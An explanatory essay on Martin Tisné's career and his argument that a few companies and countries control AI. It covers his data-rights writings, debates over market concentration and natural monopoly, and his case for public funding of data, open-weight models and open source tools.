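# Martin Tisné on concentration of power in the AI industry

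## Who is Martin Tisné, and where did his argument begin?

Martin Tisné is a philanthropy executive who works on AI policy. He is chief executive of AI Collaborative, one of a group of organisations that eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up. He also founded and chairs Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that began at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. He argues that a few companies and two countries, the United States and China, have too much control over AI, and that governments and foundations should pay for shared data, open source tools and smaller models. Before AI he worked on foreign aid, open government and personal data. Much of his argument about AI goes back to three pieces on data rights that he published between 2018 and 2021.

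People in AI policy often speak of the AI stack, meaning the layers needed to build and run AI. Tisné lists infrastructure (chips and cloud), models, data and applications. "Compute" usually means the chips and data centre capacity used to train and run models. The layers depend on one another. For example, a hospital's note-taking application sends a doctor's speech to a model that a developer trained on data, and both training and running the model require compute that somebody owns or rents. Tisné worked on the data layer first.

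### Aid, open government and Luminate

Tisné studied at Oxford and the London School of Economics, according to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' profile *Martin Tisné*. In his early projects, he tried to make governments and donors disclose what they do. The Paris Peace Forum's speaker biography, *Martin Tisné*, credits him with co-founding Publish What You Fund, which campaigns for transparency in foreign aid, and Integrity Watch Afghanistan, an anti-corruption group. It also says he founded the Open Government Partnership "alongside the Obama White House". In Schaake and Tisné's Q&A on *The Data Delusion*, his 2020 paper, Tisné says more modestly that he "helped found" the Partnership, a forum in which 79 countries were by then working on reforms with civil society groups.

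He then joined Omidyar Network, the Omidyars' investment and grant-making firm, and later Luminate, a foundation it spun off in 2018, where he led the work on data and digital rights. Silicon Flatirons' *Martin Tisné*, a biography from those years, also lists him as a board member of the Open Data Institute and a member of the UK's AI Council.

Tisné campaigned for governments to open their own records. At Luminate he became troubled by companies collecting other people's data, and he became a critic of how they use it. The two positions are consistent because in both cases a powerful institution has information that the people it affects cannot check.

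### Why individual consent fails

In *It's time for a Bill of Data Rights*, Tisné (2018) rejected a popular answer to the power of data companies, that people should own their data, as "flawed" and "counterproductive". The law professor Eric Posner and the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier had argued for treating data as a possession, and Mark Zuckerberg and Tim Cook had used similar language. Tisné pointed out that one person's data is of little use to a marketer or an insurer. An insurer also needs thousands of other people's records, which it can use to sort customers into types such as "heavy smoker with a drink habit", in Tisné's example. Owning one's own records does not correct unfair sorting.

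In an invented example, a woman refuses to let a health insurer use her phone, shopping or fitness data. Ten thousand other customers of her age and postcode have agreed to share theirs, and 3,000 of them made a large claim within five years. When she asks for a quote, she has to give her age and address. The insurer groups her with those customers, estimates her chance of a large claim at 30%, and sets her price accordingly. Her refusal made almost no difference, since adding her data to the set would have moved the estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If she is unusually healthy, she still pays a price based on her neighbours' claims. The insurer has broken no promise, because the neighbours consented and she volunteered her age and address.

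She did have to supply those two facts, though. Without them, the insurer would have had only an average for all its customers, so consent still gives people some control over the details that let a company place them in a group. In *The Data Delusion*, Tisné (2020) went further and wrote that machine learning "effectively renders individual denial of consent meaningless". He reasoned that someone who stays off Facebook is surrounded by people who have joined, and they supply "just as many" data points about the refuser. He gives no measurement for that claim, and it is probably too strong, but his argument requires only that one person's refusal cannot stop a company from learning about the group and applying what it has learned to that person.

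The 2020 paper compares data to carbon dioxide. Other people's emissions affect a person more than their own do, and Tisné thinks the same is true of data: "We are prisoners of other people's consent." He divides the harms into individual, inferred and optimised ones. The law already covers individual harm, such as when an employer rejects someone because of their recorded age. For inferred harm, he cites researchers who used public photographs from an American dating site to develop algorithms for guessing people's sexuality from their faces. Such a system may do great harm to the people it later labels, rightly or wrongly, even if those in the photographs lose nothing. Optimised harm comes from what a system is tuned to do, as when YouTube's recommendations lead viewers from videos of political rallies to conspiracy theories.

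Tisné also makes a weaker argument, based on money. Facebook earned about $10 per user in 2018 and $22 billion in total, so any one person's data is worth little to it, while the aggregate is worth a great deal. He concludes that the harm an individual can demonstrate is minimal. But the $10 measures what Facebook gained from a user, not what the user lost. A person whom an algorithm shuts out of a job has lost far more than that. The real difficulty is proving the harm, and Tisné's example of David Carroll illustrates this well. Carroll, a professor, went to court to recover his data from Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of Facebook's 2018 privacy scandal. He hoped to learn how such companies affect democracy, but he had a legal claim only to his own file, and he lost his appeal.

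Tisné explains the gap historically. After the Second World War, human rights law concentrated on protecting groups, because the Nazis had murdered people for belonging to them. As computers spread in the 1970s, lawmakers shifted their focus to the individual and to informed consent, first in France's 1978 data protection law and eventually in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2018. Meanwhile, technology companies moved from studying individuals to studying groups. A claim under the GDPR must centre on the person who suffered the harm. Tisné compares this to requiring a case about a whole country's emissions to prove their effect on one person.

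The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen similarly argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that individual claims with individual remedies cannot represent the effects of data production on whole populations.

### The remedies he proposed

In his 2018 essay, Tisné called for a Bill of Data Rights that would protect people against unreasonable surveillance, covert manipulation of their behaviour and unfair discrimination on the basis of data. In a passage that Boing Boing (2018) reprinted, he admitted that such rights would be hard to agree on and harder to legislate, and that lobbyists would fight over the details. The three rights are statements of principle that leave open who could sue and what would count as proof.

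*The Data Delusion* was more practical and sketched a Public Interest Data Bill. Before using a high-risk algorithm, companies and governments would have to open up the data and source code behind it, publish an assessment of how it affects different groups, and give the public a say. Organisations as well as individuals could file requests. The bill would cover partly automated decisions and non-personal data, both of which largely escape the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Regulators would also need money, because half of Europe's data protection authorities had five or fewer technical experts.

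A year later, Tisné proposed two legal routes in *Collective data rights can stop big tech from obliterating privacy* (2021), an essay for *MIT Technology Review*. One was collective action, in which many people with similar complaints sue together. This makes a case worth bringing even when each person's damages are tiny. In November 2020, the European Parliament had passed a measure requiring all 27 member states to allow it. The other was France's 2016 Digital Republic law, which lets anyone request the source code of the algorithms that public bodies use for administrative decisions. An advocacy group can make the request without first finding a "perfect plaintiff" who can prove harm.

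Tisné himself had doubts about the first route. In the interview he and Schaake published about the 2020 paper, he worried that class actions would have no lasting effect as long as they depended on the experiences of individuals, and he cited *Lloyd v Google*, a British claim over iPhone data. He was right about that case, which the UK Supreme Court rejected in November 2021 because the claim offered no proof of damage to each individual. Collective action works well when thousands of people have suffered the same visible injury, but poorly for the inferred harms Tisné describes, since by his own account people often do not know which group an algorithm has put them in. The French law fits his diagnosis better, but it covers only the public sector and so could not have applied to Facebook or Google.

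### Replies from Latin America

In 2021 Luminate, Tisné's employer and the publisher of his paper, published a series of responses from Latin American digital rights researchers. The venue was sympathetic to him, and all the contributors below accept that data can do collective harm, but they still found problems with his remedy.

Mariana Valente and Francisco Brito Cruz of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, observed that Brazil already has the kind of collective protection Tisné wanted Europe to create. Its courts protect "collective and diffuse interests" in environmental and consumer cases. Brazil lacks Europe's long practice of protecting personal data, so its task is to apply an old collective procedure to a new body of data law. Their more fundamental concern was that "public interest" is an open concept, like "sustainable development", which somebody has to define. They asked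 whether the bill would rest on democracy, equality or human dignity, and warned that a vague term gives officials discretion, which is dangerous where business interests can capture the government.

In *Collective challenges and opportunities in data protection*, Javier Pallero of the campaign group Access Now thought the transparency proposals were solid. But he noted that data protection authorities in much of the region lack independence and resources, and that some countries have no comprehensive law for them to enforce. In his view, collective rights added to such a system would be a novelty for academics to discuss. He also stressed that the state is often an offender and exempts itself from the rules. Tisné's bill applies to governments and calls for better-funded regulators, but it relies on the same governments to pass it and pay for it.

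Pallero gave an example that supports Tisné's argument. Advertisers were proposing to stop tracking individuals with cookies and instead target "anonymised" groups with shared interests. This could expose a whole vulnerable group at once, even though it looks like progress by the standards of individual privacy.

### From data rights to AI

Tisné sat on the Artificial Intelligence Commission that the French government appointed in September 2023. Its other members included Yann LeCun and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. In *Our AI* (2024), the commission called for France to drop some of the prior authorisations that researchers need for health records, and to build the technical infrastructure for training models on French and European cultural works while respecting copyright. It also called for "a new, collective way of managing data". It argued that the GDPR centres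 on the individual while the benefits of data are mainly collective, and that this mismatch had favoured the digital giants.

That is very close to *The Data Delusion*, but the report was a majority consensus of the commission's members and does not identify who contributed what. The purpose had also shifted. In 2020 Tisné wanted collective rules mainly to restrain the use of data, and he cited as a warning a British health minister's statement that data protection should not hold up the pandemic response. The commission wanted more use of data, including health data, and hoped joint governance would allow this without weakening individual protection. It also proposed an international fund for public interest AI, with €500 million a year for free and open services and independent research.

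Tisné took over AI Collaborative in November 2023, while the commission was at work. AI Collaborative belongs to The Omidyar Group, the umbrella for the Omidyar family's philanthropic organisations, and is listed as one of its initiatives in The Omidyar Group's *Initiatives & Grants*. A newer page, The Omidyar Group's *What We Do*, lists "The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest", almost certainly the same body under a fuller name, alongside Omidyar Network and Luminate, and says that all of them operate independently. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) instead calls it "the Omidyar Network's AI Collaborative", but Omidyar Network is a sister organisation. The mix-up is understandable, because Omidyar Network joined nine other foundations in a separate AI initiative worth more than $200 million in the month Tisné started (Omidyar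 Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, 2023).

The two Omidyar Group pages also describe AI Collaborative's purpose differently. According to the older one, it exists to help regulate AI on democratic principles and give the public a voice in that regulation, while the newer one describes it as bringing together attention and money "to help build, govern, and advance AI in the public interest". Some of this work is alongside the firms whose power worries Tisné. ROOST's *Partnerships* names AI Collaborative as a founding partner of that online safety project, together with Google and OpenAI. Tisné also sits with people from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta on the board of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups.

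Tisné became France's envoy for public interest AI for the 2025 summit, where he launched Current AI. He uses the envoy title in his Bluesky profile (Tisné, 2025). He still held the belief from his data-rights years that data "is about power", as he put it in 2018, and that people have to govern it together because no individual can bargain over it alone. In 2020 he expected lawmakers to do most of the work, through disclosure and sanctions, but by 2025 he was raising money to build things. "Public interest", once part of the title of a proposed bill, was now the stated aim of a fund. Valente and Brito Cruz had asked who decides what the phrase means, and their question now applied to grants as well as laws.

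## Why does he see control by a few companies as a problem, and is AI that concentrated?

The French government gave its reasons for Tisné's part of the Paris summit in its February 2025 *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. It expected three harms if AI kept developing as it was. Inequality would grow between those who control AI and those who use it. Progress would stay within a small circle of private companies, at the expense of other developers and of the sovereignty of countries with no leverage over the technology. Society would also miss chances to solve major problems such as cancer.

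The government wrote that passage and quoted Tisné separately. In his press kit quotation, he argues that AI models will affect how many women find work and whether researchers discover treatments for incurable diseases. He sees these as collective choices and concludes that "society must remain in control". He does not mention companies in the quotation.

The government blamed the missed chances on scarce data and scattered public interest AI projects, not on concentration. Public interest AI is AI that people build and govern to meet needs the market serves poorly. Fifty competing AI companies would have the same trouble if they could not get hospitals' records of cancer treatment. This harm is a reason to pay for shared data however many companies there are.

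### The argument, step by step

Tisné has written and spoken about the companies themselves elsewhere. He does not set out a formal argument, but put together, his statements amount to this:

1. AI will affect work, health and equality of opportunity, so the public should have a say in how it develops.
2. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, control technology that everyone else needs.
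3. Customers and countries that depend on those companies cannot easily leave, so they have little say.
4. The market has not settled, and open technology could still spread control more widely.
5. Governments and foundations should therefore pay for open alternatives.

Tisné told Fortune in an interview that the market had not settled and "could go either way", towards a few firms with proprietary models or towards wider access through open ones. A year later, in an essay for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), he argued that getting locked in to a vendor "is not innovative. It is monopolistic. And monopolies kill innovation." He also wanted countries to break out of the "monopolistic orbit of technology giants".

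Customers can be locked in to a supplier, meaning that leaving would be very difficult or expensive, even when the supplier has no monopoly. A hospital might choose its note-taking application from five competing suppliers. Two years later, its doctors know the product, its records are in the supplier's format, and switching would take months. The supplier can now raise the price, even though the market still has five firms. Tisné's point about dependence therefore holds even if AI turns out to be competitive, but "monopolistic" is the wrong word for that dependence.

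Tisné doesn't call for competition authorities to restrain the companies or break them up in the Fortune interview or the 2026 essay, though someone who accepted the first four steps might. He wants states to "embrace their market-shaping role", by which he means deciding which parts of the AI stack a country should control, which it can buy from abroad and which should be open. One of his models is open banking in the UK, where the competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with rivals. He isn't against regulation in general. He proposed a data bill in 2020, and AI Collaborative began as an initiative to help regulate AI.

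A year before Tisné's essay, the same institute published *Big Tech's AI Isn't The Future Europe Needs* (2025), which did recommend antitrust as one way to tackle the largest companies' power. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister for Europe and foreign affairs, was closer to Tisné. Hersey (2025) reported in *Open source, not DMA, is needed for AI competition issues* that Barrot told the Paris summit the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, might not be enough for AI, and that Europe might need open source instead.

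### How concentrated is each layer?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). Its findings differ widely between layers of the AI stack.

Chips and cloud computing fit Tisné's description best. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use for AI, and the three largest cloud providers had 74% of the cloud market. Nvidia's share of all AI chips was lower than 90%, because Google's own AI chips are not GPUs. The cloud figure also includes uses other than AI, such as ordinary websites and file storage. *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), an article in Tech Policy Press, put the combined cloud share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at two-thirds. The two sources may define the market differently, so the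 lower figure does not prove that the share fell.

Catching up would be expensive. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology firms made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025 and were forecast to make $660 billion in 2026.

Models look quite different. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 models in use, up from 22. Such counts can flatter a market, since one popular model may have more users than the other 452 together. The OECD therefore also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance a buyer can get at each price. Suppose model A scores 60 on a set of tests and costs $1, model B scores 60 and costs $2, and model C scores 80 and costs $10. A and C are on this frontier, but B is not, because A does as well for less. (A cheap and modest model can qualify, so the term differs from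 "frontier model", which means one of the most capable models at a given time.)

Over three years the number of developers on the Economic Frontier rose from two to eight, and they typically stay there for only a few months, which would not happen in a monopoly. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms lead it, and it found data on market shares hard to obtain. Its figures show that better models keep appearing, but not how many customers switch to them.

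The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models also fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But developers charge by the token, which is a word or fragment of a word. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots. A task that needs ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price per token costs twice as much, so customers can face larger bills even while developers compete hard on price.

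The OECD describes risks in data and applications but gives no market shares for either. Companies can sign exclusive deals for data, and those with many users can learn from how people use their products. *The State of Competition in the AI Stack*, the Toulouse School of Economics' summary of a January 2026 roundtable, reports one contributor's view that developers had largely used up the public web and would now compete for private datasets. Tisné's claim of concentration is hardest to check for data, which was his first subject.

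### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Competition between model developers might be temporary. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two could. Railways are the classic example, because a second company would have to lay a second track.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. Economic Policy's summary of their work, *AI monopolies*, gives the reasons. Training has a high fixed cost. Google spent an estimated $650 million to train its Gemini model, and the cost of training the most advanced models was doubling every six months. Data gives large firms another advantage. An estimated 79% of major American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawler, whereas Google, Microsoft and Meta already had huge datasets of their own.

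Vipra and Korinek also worried about vertical integration, where one firm operates in several layers of the stack. A company that owns both a cloud service and popular office software can train a model on its own machines and offer it to millions of existing customers. A newcomer may have to rent compute from that same company and find customers from scratch. They warned that, in the worst case, one or two providers could control a significant part of the economy.

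In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the arguments from cost and data. They argue mainly against Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), two law professors who want governments to use antimonopoly tools to regulate AI before harm occurs, but they regard Vipra and Korinek's economic reasoning as similar.

Goldstein and Salib compare the cost of training a model with the size of the market. In their rough figures, a developer spends $1 billion on training a model and $5 billion on running it, and earns more than $10 billion. If two firms each trained such a model and split the customers, they would spend $7 billion in total, against $6 billion for a single firm. Because one firm can serve the market for less, this is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, despite the essay's title. But the second training run adds only a sixth to the total cost, and both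 firms can afford to compete as long as they do not cut prices to the bare cost of running the models. Goldstein and Salib also think differences between products, such as Claude's strength in coding, make it harder for one firm to take the whole market. The weak point in their argument is the $1 billion training cost, a speculative figure for GPT-5 that probably leaves out much of the research behind the model.

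Goldstein and Salib also argue that following the leaders is cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a better one, V3, for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons to expect this to continue. First, the research group Epoch AI estimates that better methods halve the cost of training about every eight months. Second, performance rises slowly with compute, so a developer willing to accept a slightly weaker model can save a lot of money. They estimate that the followers are about six months behind.

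The two sides' figures are compatible, because building a frontier model can get more expensive while matching an older one gets cheaper. If a frontier model costs $100 million to train and the cost of frontier models doubles every six months, a new one costs $1.6 billion two years later. If the cost of matching the original model halves every eight months, it falls to $12.5 million over the same period. The dispute then depends on how much customers will pay to avoid being six months behind. A hospital that wants help with its notes would probably pay very little, but a bank that wants to find flaws in its software before attackers do might pay a lot.

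The argument about data has held up less well. More users were supposed to produce more data, which would improve the model and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical ones, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers can build the good problems and virtual environments this requires without a large user base. The work Goldstein and Salib criticise mostly predates this change.

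Their reply is convincing for mathematics and coding, but less so for the medical uses Tisné has in mind, because a virtual environment cannot provide data on how real patients responded to a cancer drug. The OECD also points to a newer feedback loop, in which AI models help improve AI models. If the leaders gain most from that, the six-month gap could widen.

Goldstein and Salib leave vertical integration out of their analysis for clarity, and they concede that chips and cloud look substantially more concentrated than models. They note that integration can increase competition, as when Google challenged Nvidia by making its own AI chips, but they do not rebut this part of Vipra and Korinek's case. Others share the concern. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* examines how firms might extend their power from one layer to another. The French competition authority's *Competition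 and AI* lists partnerships that could shut out rivals among its main concerns. The panel at the Toulouse roundtable, which included OpenAI and Google staff, was fairly relaxed about competition, but even there one participant said that many start-ups partner with large technology firms out of necessity.

Goldstein and Salib would also dispute Tisné's statement that monopolies kill innovation. They cite Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, for the view that firms innovate most when they face real competition but can still profit from success. Tisné's claim is too broad for a market where the leaders overtake one another every few months. It is more plausible for the locked-in hospital, because the supplier has little reason to improve a product the hospital cannot stop using.

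They advise governments to do nothing about market power for now. They doubt that a publicly funded developer could compete with private ones for engineers and chips. But they would support a public project with a specific goal that the market was unlikely to pursue, which is close to Tisné's idea of public interest AI.

### Competition without leverage

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045. Fierce competition holds their profit margins to about 1%, and most of the gains go to the rest of society. The companies have no monopoly power, but Goldstein and Salib still call them "immensely powerful".

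Market share helps to show whether a customer can go elsewhere, but political power also depends on who writes the rules and who can cut off the supply. According to the OECD, the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China. A ministry in Nairobi might get a good price by having eight model developers compete for its business. But if the US government restricted exports, competition between American companies would not help the ministry, and it would have to turn to Chinese companies.

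The OECD lists export controls, service disruptions and selective access among the risks for countries that rely on imported AI. Its example of selective access is Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos models only to selected companies, for cybersecurity reasons. Anthropic may have been right to be careful, but the countries it left out had no part in the decision.

Large companies can also influence the rules that govern them. Economic Policy emphasises Vipra and Korinek's warning about regulatory capture, in which AI monopolies become powerful enough to steer regulation in their favour. A group of competing firms could do the same by lobbying together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he fears that a handful of companies or people will end up controlling AI and nobody else will have a say (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026)),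 though OpenAI would presumably be one of those companies.

All this gives Tisné a reason not to put antitrust first, although he does not make this argument himself. Splitting an American company into three would give customers more choice, but Kenya would still depend on American suppliers. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do more for Kenya because the developer cannot take back a copy the country already has. Kenya would still need chips to run it.

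Tisné told Fortune that countries other than the United States and China are "more in the same boat" than they think. That is roughly true of AI models, but much less true of chips. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that make advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of the chips themselves. The Netherlands can therefore bargain with the United States and China in a way that Chile and Nigeria, two of Current AI's first supporters, cannot.

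## Why does he put data and open technology ahead of computing power?

Tisné would rather put public money into data and open source tools, with "a certain amount of compute of course", even though chips and cloud are the most concentrated layers of the AI stack. He explained why most fully in his February 2026 essay for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, written ahead of the AI Impact Summit in Delhi.

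### Sovereignty as resilience

AI sovereignty usually means a country's control over the AI it depends on. Tisné thinks only the United States and China can aspire to control every layer of the stack. For nearly everyone else it costs too much, and the necessary technology, expertise and energy are unevenly spread. He tells other countries to accept this and aim for resilience.

He calls a country fragile when its AI depends on the choices of a few actors, and argues that openness makes it less so. He defines an open model as one that anyone may use, study, modify and share. If the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt, users keep their copies and can pay somebody else to maintain them.

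He therefore thinks middle powers (countries other than the United States and China that want influence over AI) should build an open stack together. He says France, Germany, Nigeria, India and Morocco have more in common on AI than divides them. His model is the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members tried to stay neutral in the Cold War. Each country would adapt the shared stack to its own needs and build only what has to be local.

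Tisné treats openness and resilience as almost the same thing, but a country can also become more resilient by buying from several suppliers. A ministry with contracts for three proprietary models may be safer than one that runs an open model on a single rented cloud.

Governments can open parts of the AI stack, share them with other countries, build them at home or buy them from abroad. Tisné accepts buying a part when the cost of ending the dependence would outweigh the risk of keeping it. He doesn't say which parts belong in which category. If Morocco wanted a tool to help doctors choose cancer treatments, for example, it could start from an open model, share with other countries the cost of testing it in Arabic and French, keep the patient records at home, and import the chips.

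Tisné cites open banking as a precedent, in which the British state opened a market without creating its own bank. An AI equivalent might require suppliers to let a hospital export its records and settings in a standard format, which would directly reduce lock-in. But Britain regulated the banks it was giving orders to, while Morocco has far less power over an American cloud company. The precedent is also at least as good an argument for regulation as for public funding.

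### The missing cancer data

Tisné told Fortune that data, rather than compute, is the bottleneck for creating "public goods" in AI, meaning resources such as datasets that anyone can use. He wasn't talking about frontier models.

Breast cancer is his main example. He accepts that detection and prevention have improved, but thinks a cure will require data on treatment outcomes, and probably genetic data too. A model can learn to spot tumours from thousands of scans, but a scan taken before treatment can't show which drug would have worked. To learn that, researchers need records that link each patient's tumour and genes to their treatment and what happened over the following years.

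Little of this data is on the public internet. Tisné says that governments often hold such datasets but make them hard to use, and that they could create others that companies cannot. Even within one country, a hospital may have a patient's treatment record, a laboratory the genetic sequence and a registry the date of death, and more chips would not link those records.

Patients also have to be willing to share their data. In the Groupe d'études géopolitiques essay, Tisné writes that they would need to trust that nobody will use the data against them when they buy insurance, apply for a mortgage or go to work. He wants investment in technical ways to separate data from models, and in governance that people trust. Data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it concerns, are one option, but he says few such schemes have reached a useful scale. One existing technical method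 is federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the changes, so the records never leave the hospital. Those changes can still reveal details about patients, so hospitals need further safeguards.

All of this protects the people in the dataset, but it does not stop an insurer from using the finished model to estimate the cancer risk of somebody who never contributed. Tisné described this kind of inferred harm in 2020, and only a rule against such uses would prevent it. Genetic data makes the problem worse, because one patient's genes reveal something about her sister's. His plan for data therefore needs the collective rights he used to campaign for, although he says little about legislation in the 2026 essay.

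Tisné also argues that data has been neglected. He writes that the computing performance a dollar buys has doubled about every two years for a decade, a 32-fold increase, while methods of sharing data have "largely plateaued". The best argument for his priorities is that companies already spend enormous sums on compute. The $400 million announced for Current AI at its launch was a thousandth of what the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025. It would add little if spent on chips, but it might pay for a cancer dataset that nobody else would fund.

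The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives another reason for caution about compute. It reports concerns that public spending on compute could entrench market concentration unless governments design it carefully. A government that builds a data centre will probably fill it with Nvidia's chips. But Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, lists compute beside data and models among the resources that "public AI" should make openly accessible. A cancer tool that 50 hospitals use every day will also still need chips long after researchers have finished the dataset.

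### Smaller models and neglected tools

Tisné told Fortune that Current AI would also support smaller models for specific uses. He thinks they consume less energy and are easier to deploy safely, partly because developers can more easily check that they don't amplify bias. The safety argument is only partly convincing. A model that only transcribes consultations is easier to test than a general chatbot because its task is narrow rather than because it is small. A small model trained on one hospital's patients might work badly for patients at other hospitals.

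The better reason is that small models need less compute. Tisné argues that scaling laws, the observed patterns in how models improve with more compute and data, matter mostly at the frontier. An August 2025 result in *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, supports him by showing that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less. A clinic could run such a model on its own computer.

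The best open-weight models are much bigger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips.

Tisné also wants money for open source tools. Large companies fund the well-known projects they use, but volunteers maintain many of the small components those projects depend on. A hospital's note-taking software might rely on an audio converter that two people maintain in the evenings. He names the online safety project ROOST as one of the few well-organised exceptions.

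AI has made this neglect more dangerous. Open source developers often publish a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw by reading the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has a paid security team, but the two volunteers who maintain the audio converter do not. The finding strengthens Tisné's case for paying maintainers. It also counts against his claim that more openness means more resilience, since public code helped the attacker and nobody can withdraw the model now that its weights are public.

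### Are models becoming commodities?

Tisné says models of comparable capability are "well on the way" to becoming commodities, meaning products that buyers treat as interchangeable, so that sellers compete on price. He accepts that there are important differences at the frontier, but thinks that for most public interest uses the finished product matters more than the model inside it.

One test is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this by finding when a public closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on a general index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The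 gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, and compared it to the difference in capability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about level with GPT-5.2, released some six months earlier. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports a wider gap than Epoch's general one. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2,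 down from six to ten for earlier models. Epoch's average in October 2025 was about three months, so there is no clear sign that the overall gap is closing.

But open-weight models have become much more useful. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion.

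That revenue is also evidence against the commodity claim. Buyers don't pay extra for one farmer's wheat over another's of the same grade, but many pay extra for the leading models. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, described the Chinese models as drastically cheaper than American ones. If buyers thought the two were interchangeable, the American models would have lost most of their customers. One possible reason they haven't, given in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), is that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, which matters most to people who bring a model new problems all day.

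Tisné's narrower claim is more convincing, at least for routine work such as a hospital's note-taking. His own cancer example supports it less clearly, because researchers looking for a cure might well want the strongest model available.

The strongest open models come from China: DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen. By Raschka's measure, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The French company Mistral says its new ML4 is among the world's strongest open-weight models, according to International Business Times' *Mistral Unveils Massive New AI Model* (2026).

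For now, a "non-aligned" stack would probably include a Chinese model. A country can keep that model for good, but it cannot make Moonshot publish the next one, and Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026. Many of these models also don't meet Tisné's definition of open. People can use and modify a model if they can download its weights, but to study it properly they also need its training data and code, which developers may keep private. Epoch AI also lists some open-weight models as having restrictions on use.

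### What compute still decides

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that bear on Tisné's case. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more chips. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 in 2023, so these much better models used less than five times as much compute. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of them.

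This helps Tisné's case, because if better methods matter more than scale, countries without giant data centres can still train useful models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with little more than a quarter of GPT-4's compute, and the model scores far higher than GPT-4. But a company that follows the leaders can copy their published methods or train on their models' answers, so Moonshot may have needed less compute partly because other companies had already done large training runs.

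But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which weakens Tisné's case. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a company that quadruples its labour, by hiring people or using AI, speeds up progress only 2.1 times if it keeps the same chips, but four times if it quadruples its chips as well. The evaluation organisation METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the likely growth in research compute.

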